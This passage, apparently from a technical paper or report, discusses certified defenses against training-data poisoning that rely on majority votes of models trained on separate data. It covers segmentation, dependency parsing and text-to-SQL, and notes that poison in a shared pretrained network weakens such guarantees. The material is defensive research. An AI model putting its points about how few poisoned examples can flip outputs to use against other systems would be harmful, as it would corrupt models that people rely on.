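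The same reasoning applies directly to segmentation if the models vote on each pixel separately. The pixels take the place of the test items, and a collective certificate would bound how many pixel predictions a given number of poisoned images could change. Protecting rare classes such as pedestrians would require a separate bound for each class.

Outputs whose parts have to fit together are harder to vote on. Suppose three parsers connect the words A, B and C as follows:

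| | Head of A | Head of B | Head of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser 1 | B | C | root |
| Parser 2 | root | C | A |
| Parser 3 | B | root | A |

Even when every parser produces a valid tree, a majority vote on each attachment can attach A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a loop. The models could vote on complete trees instead, but then votes would be divided among similar answers. If 50 text-to-SQL models produce many different queries and the most common one leads by eight votes to five, two poisoned examples are enough to change the winner. Grouping queries that return the same result would help, but every query would have to be run.

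Current deep models are a long way from either kind of guarantee. The results on Ising models concern weights that have a true value, but a deep network can behave the same way with very different weights. Voting avoids this problem, but it requires training dozens of models on separate data and running all of them. Most segmentation and language models start from a network that someone else has trained, and if all 50 models start from the same one, poison in its training data can affect every vote. The certificate then covers only the examples that the developer added afterwards. To cover the earlier data as well, the developer would have to divide it and train 50 starting networks, each on a fiftieth of it.
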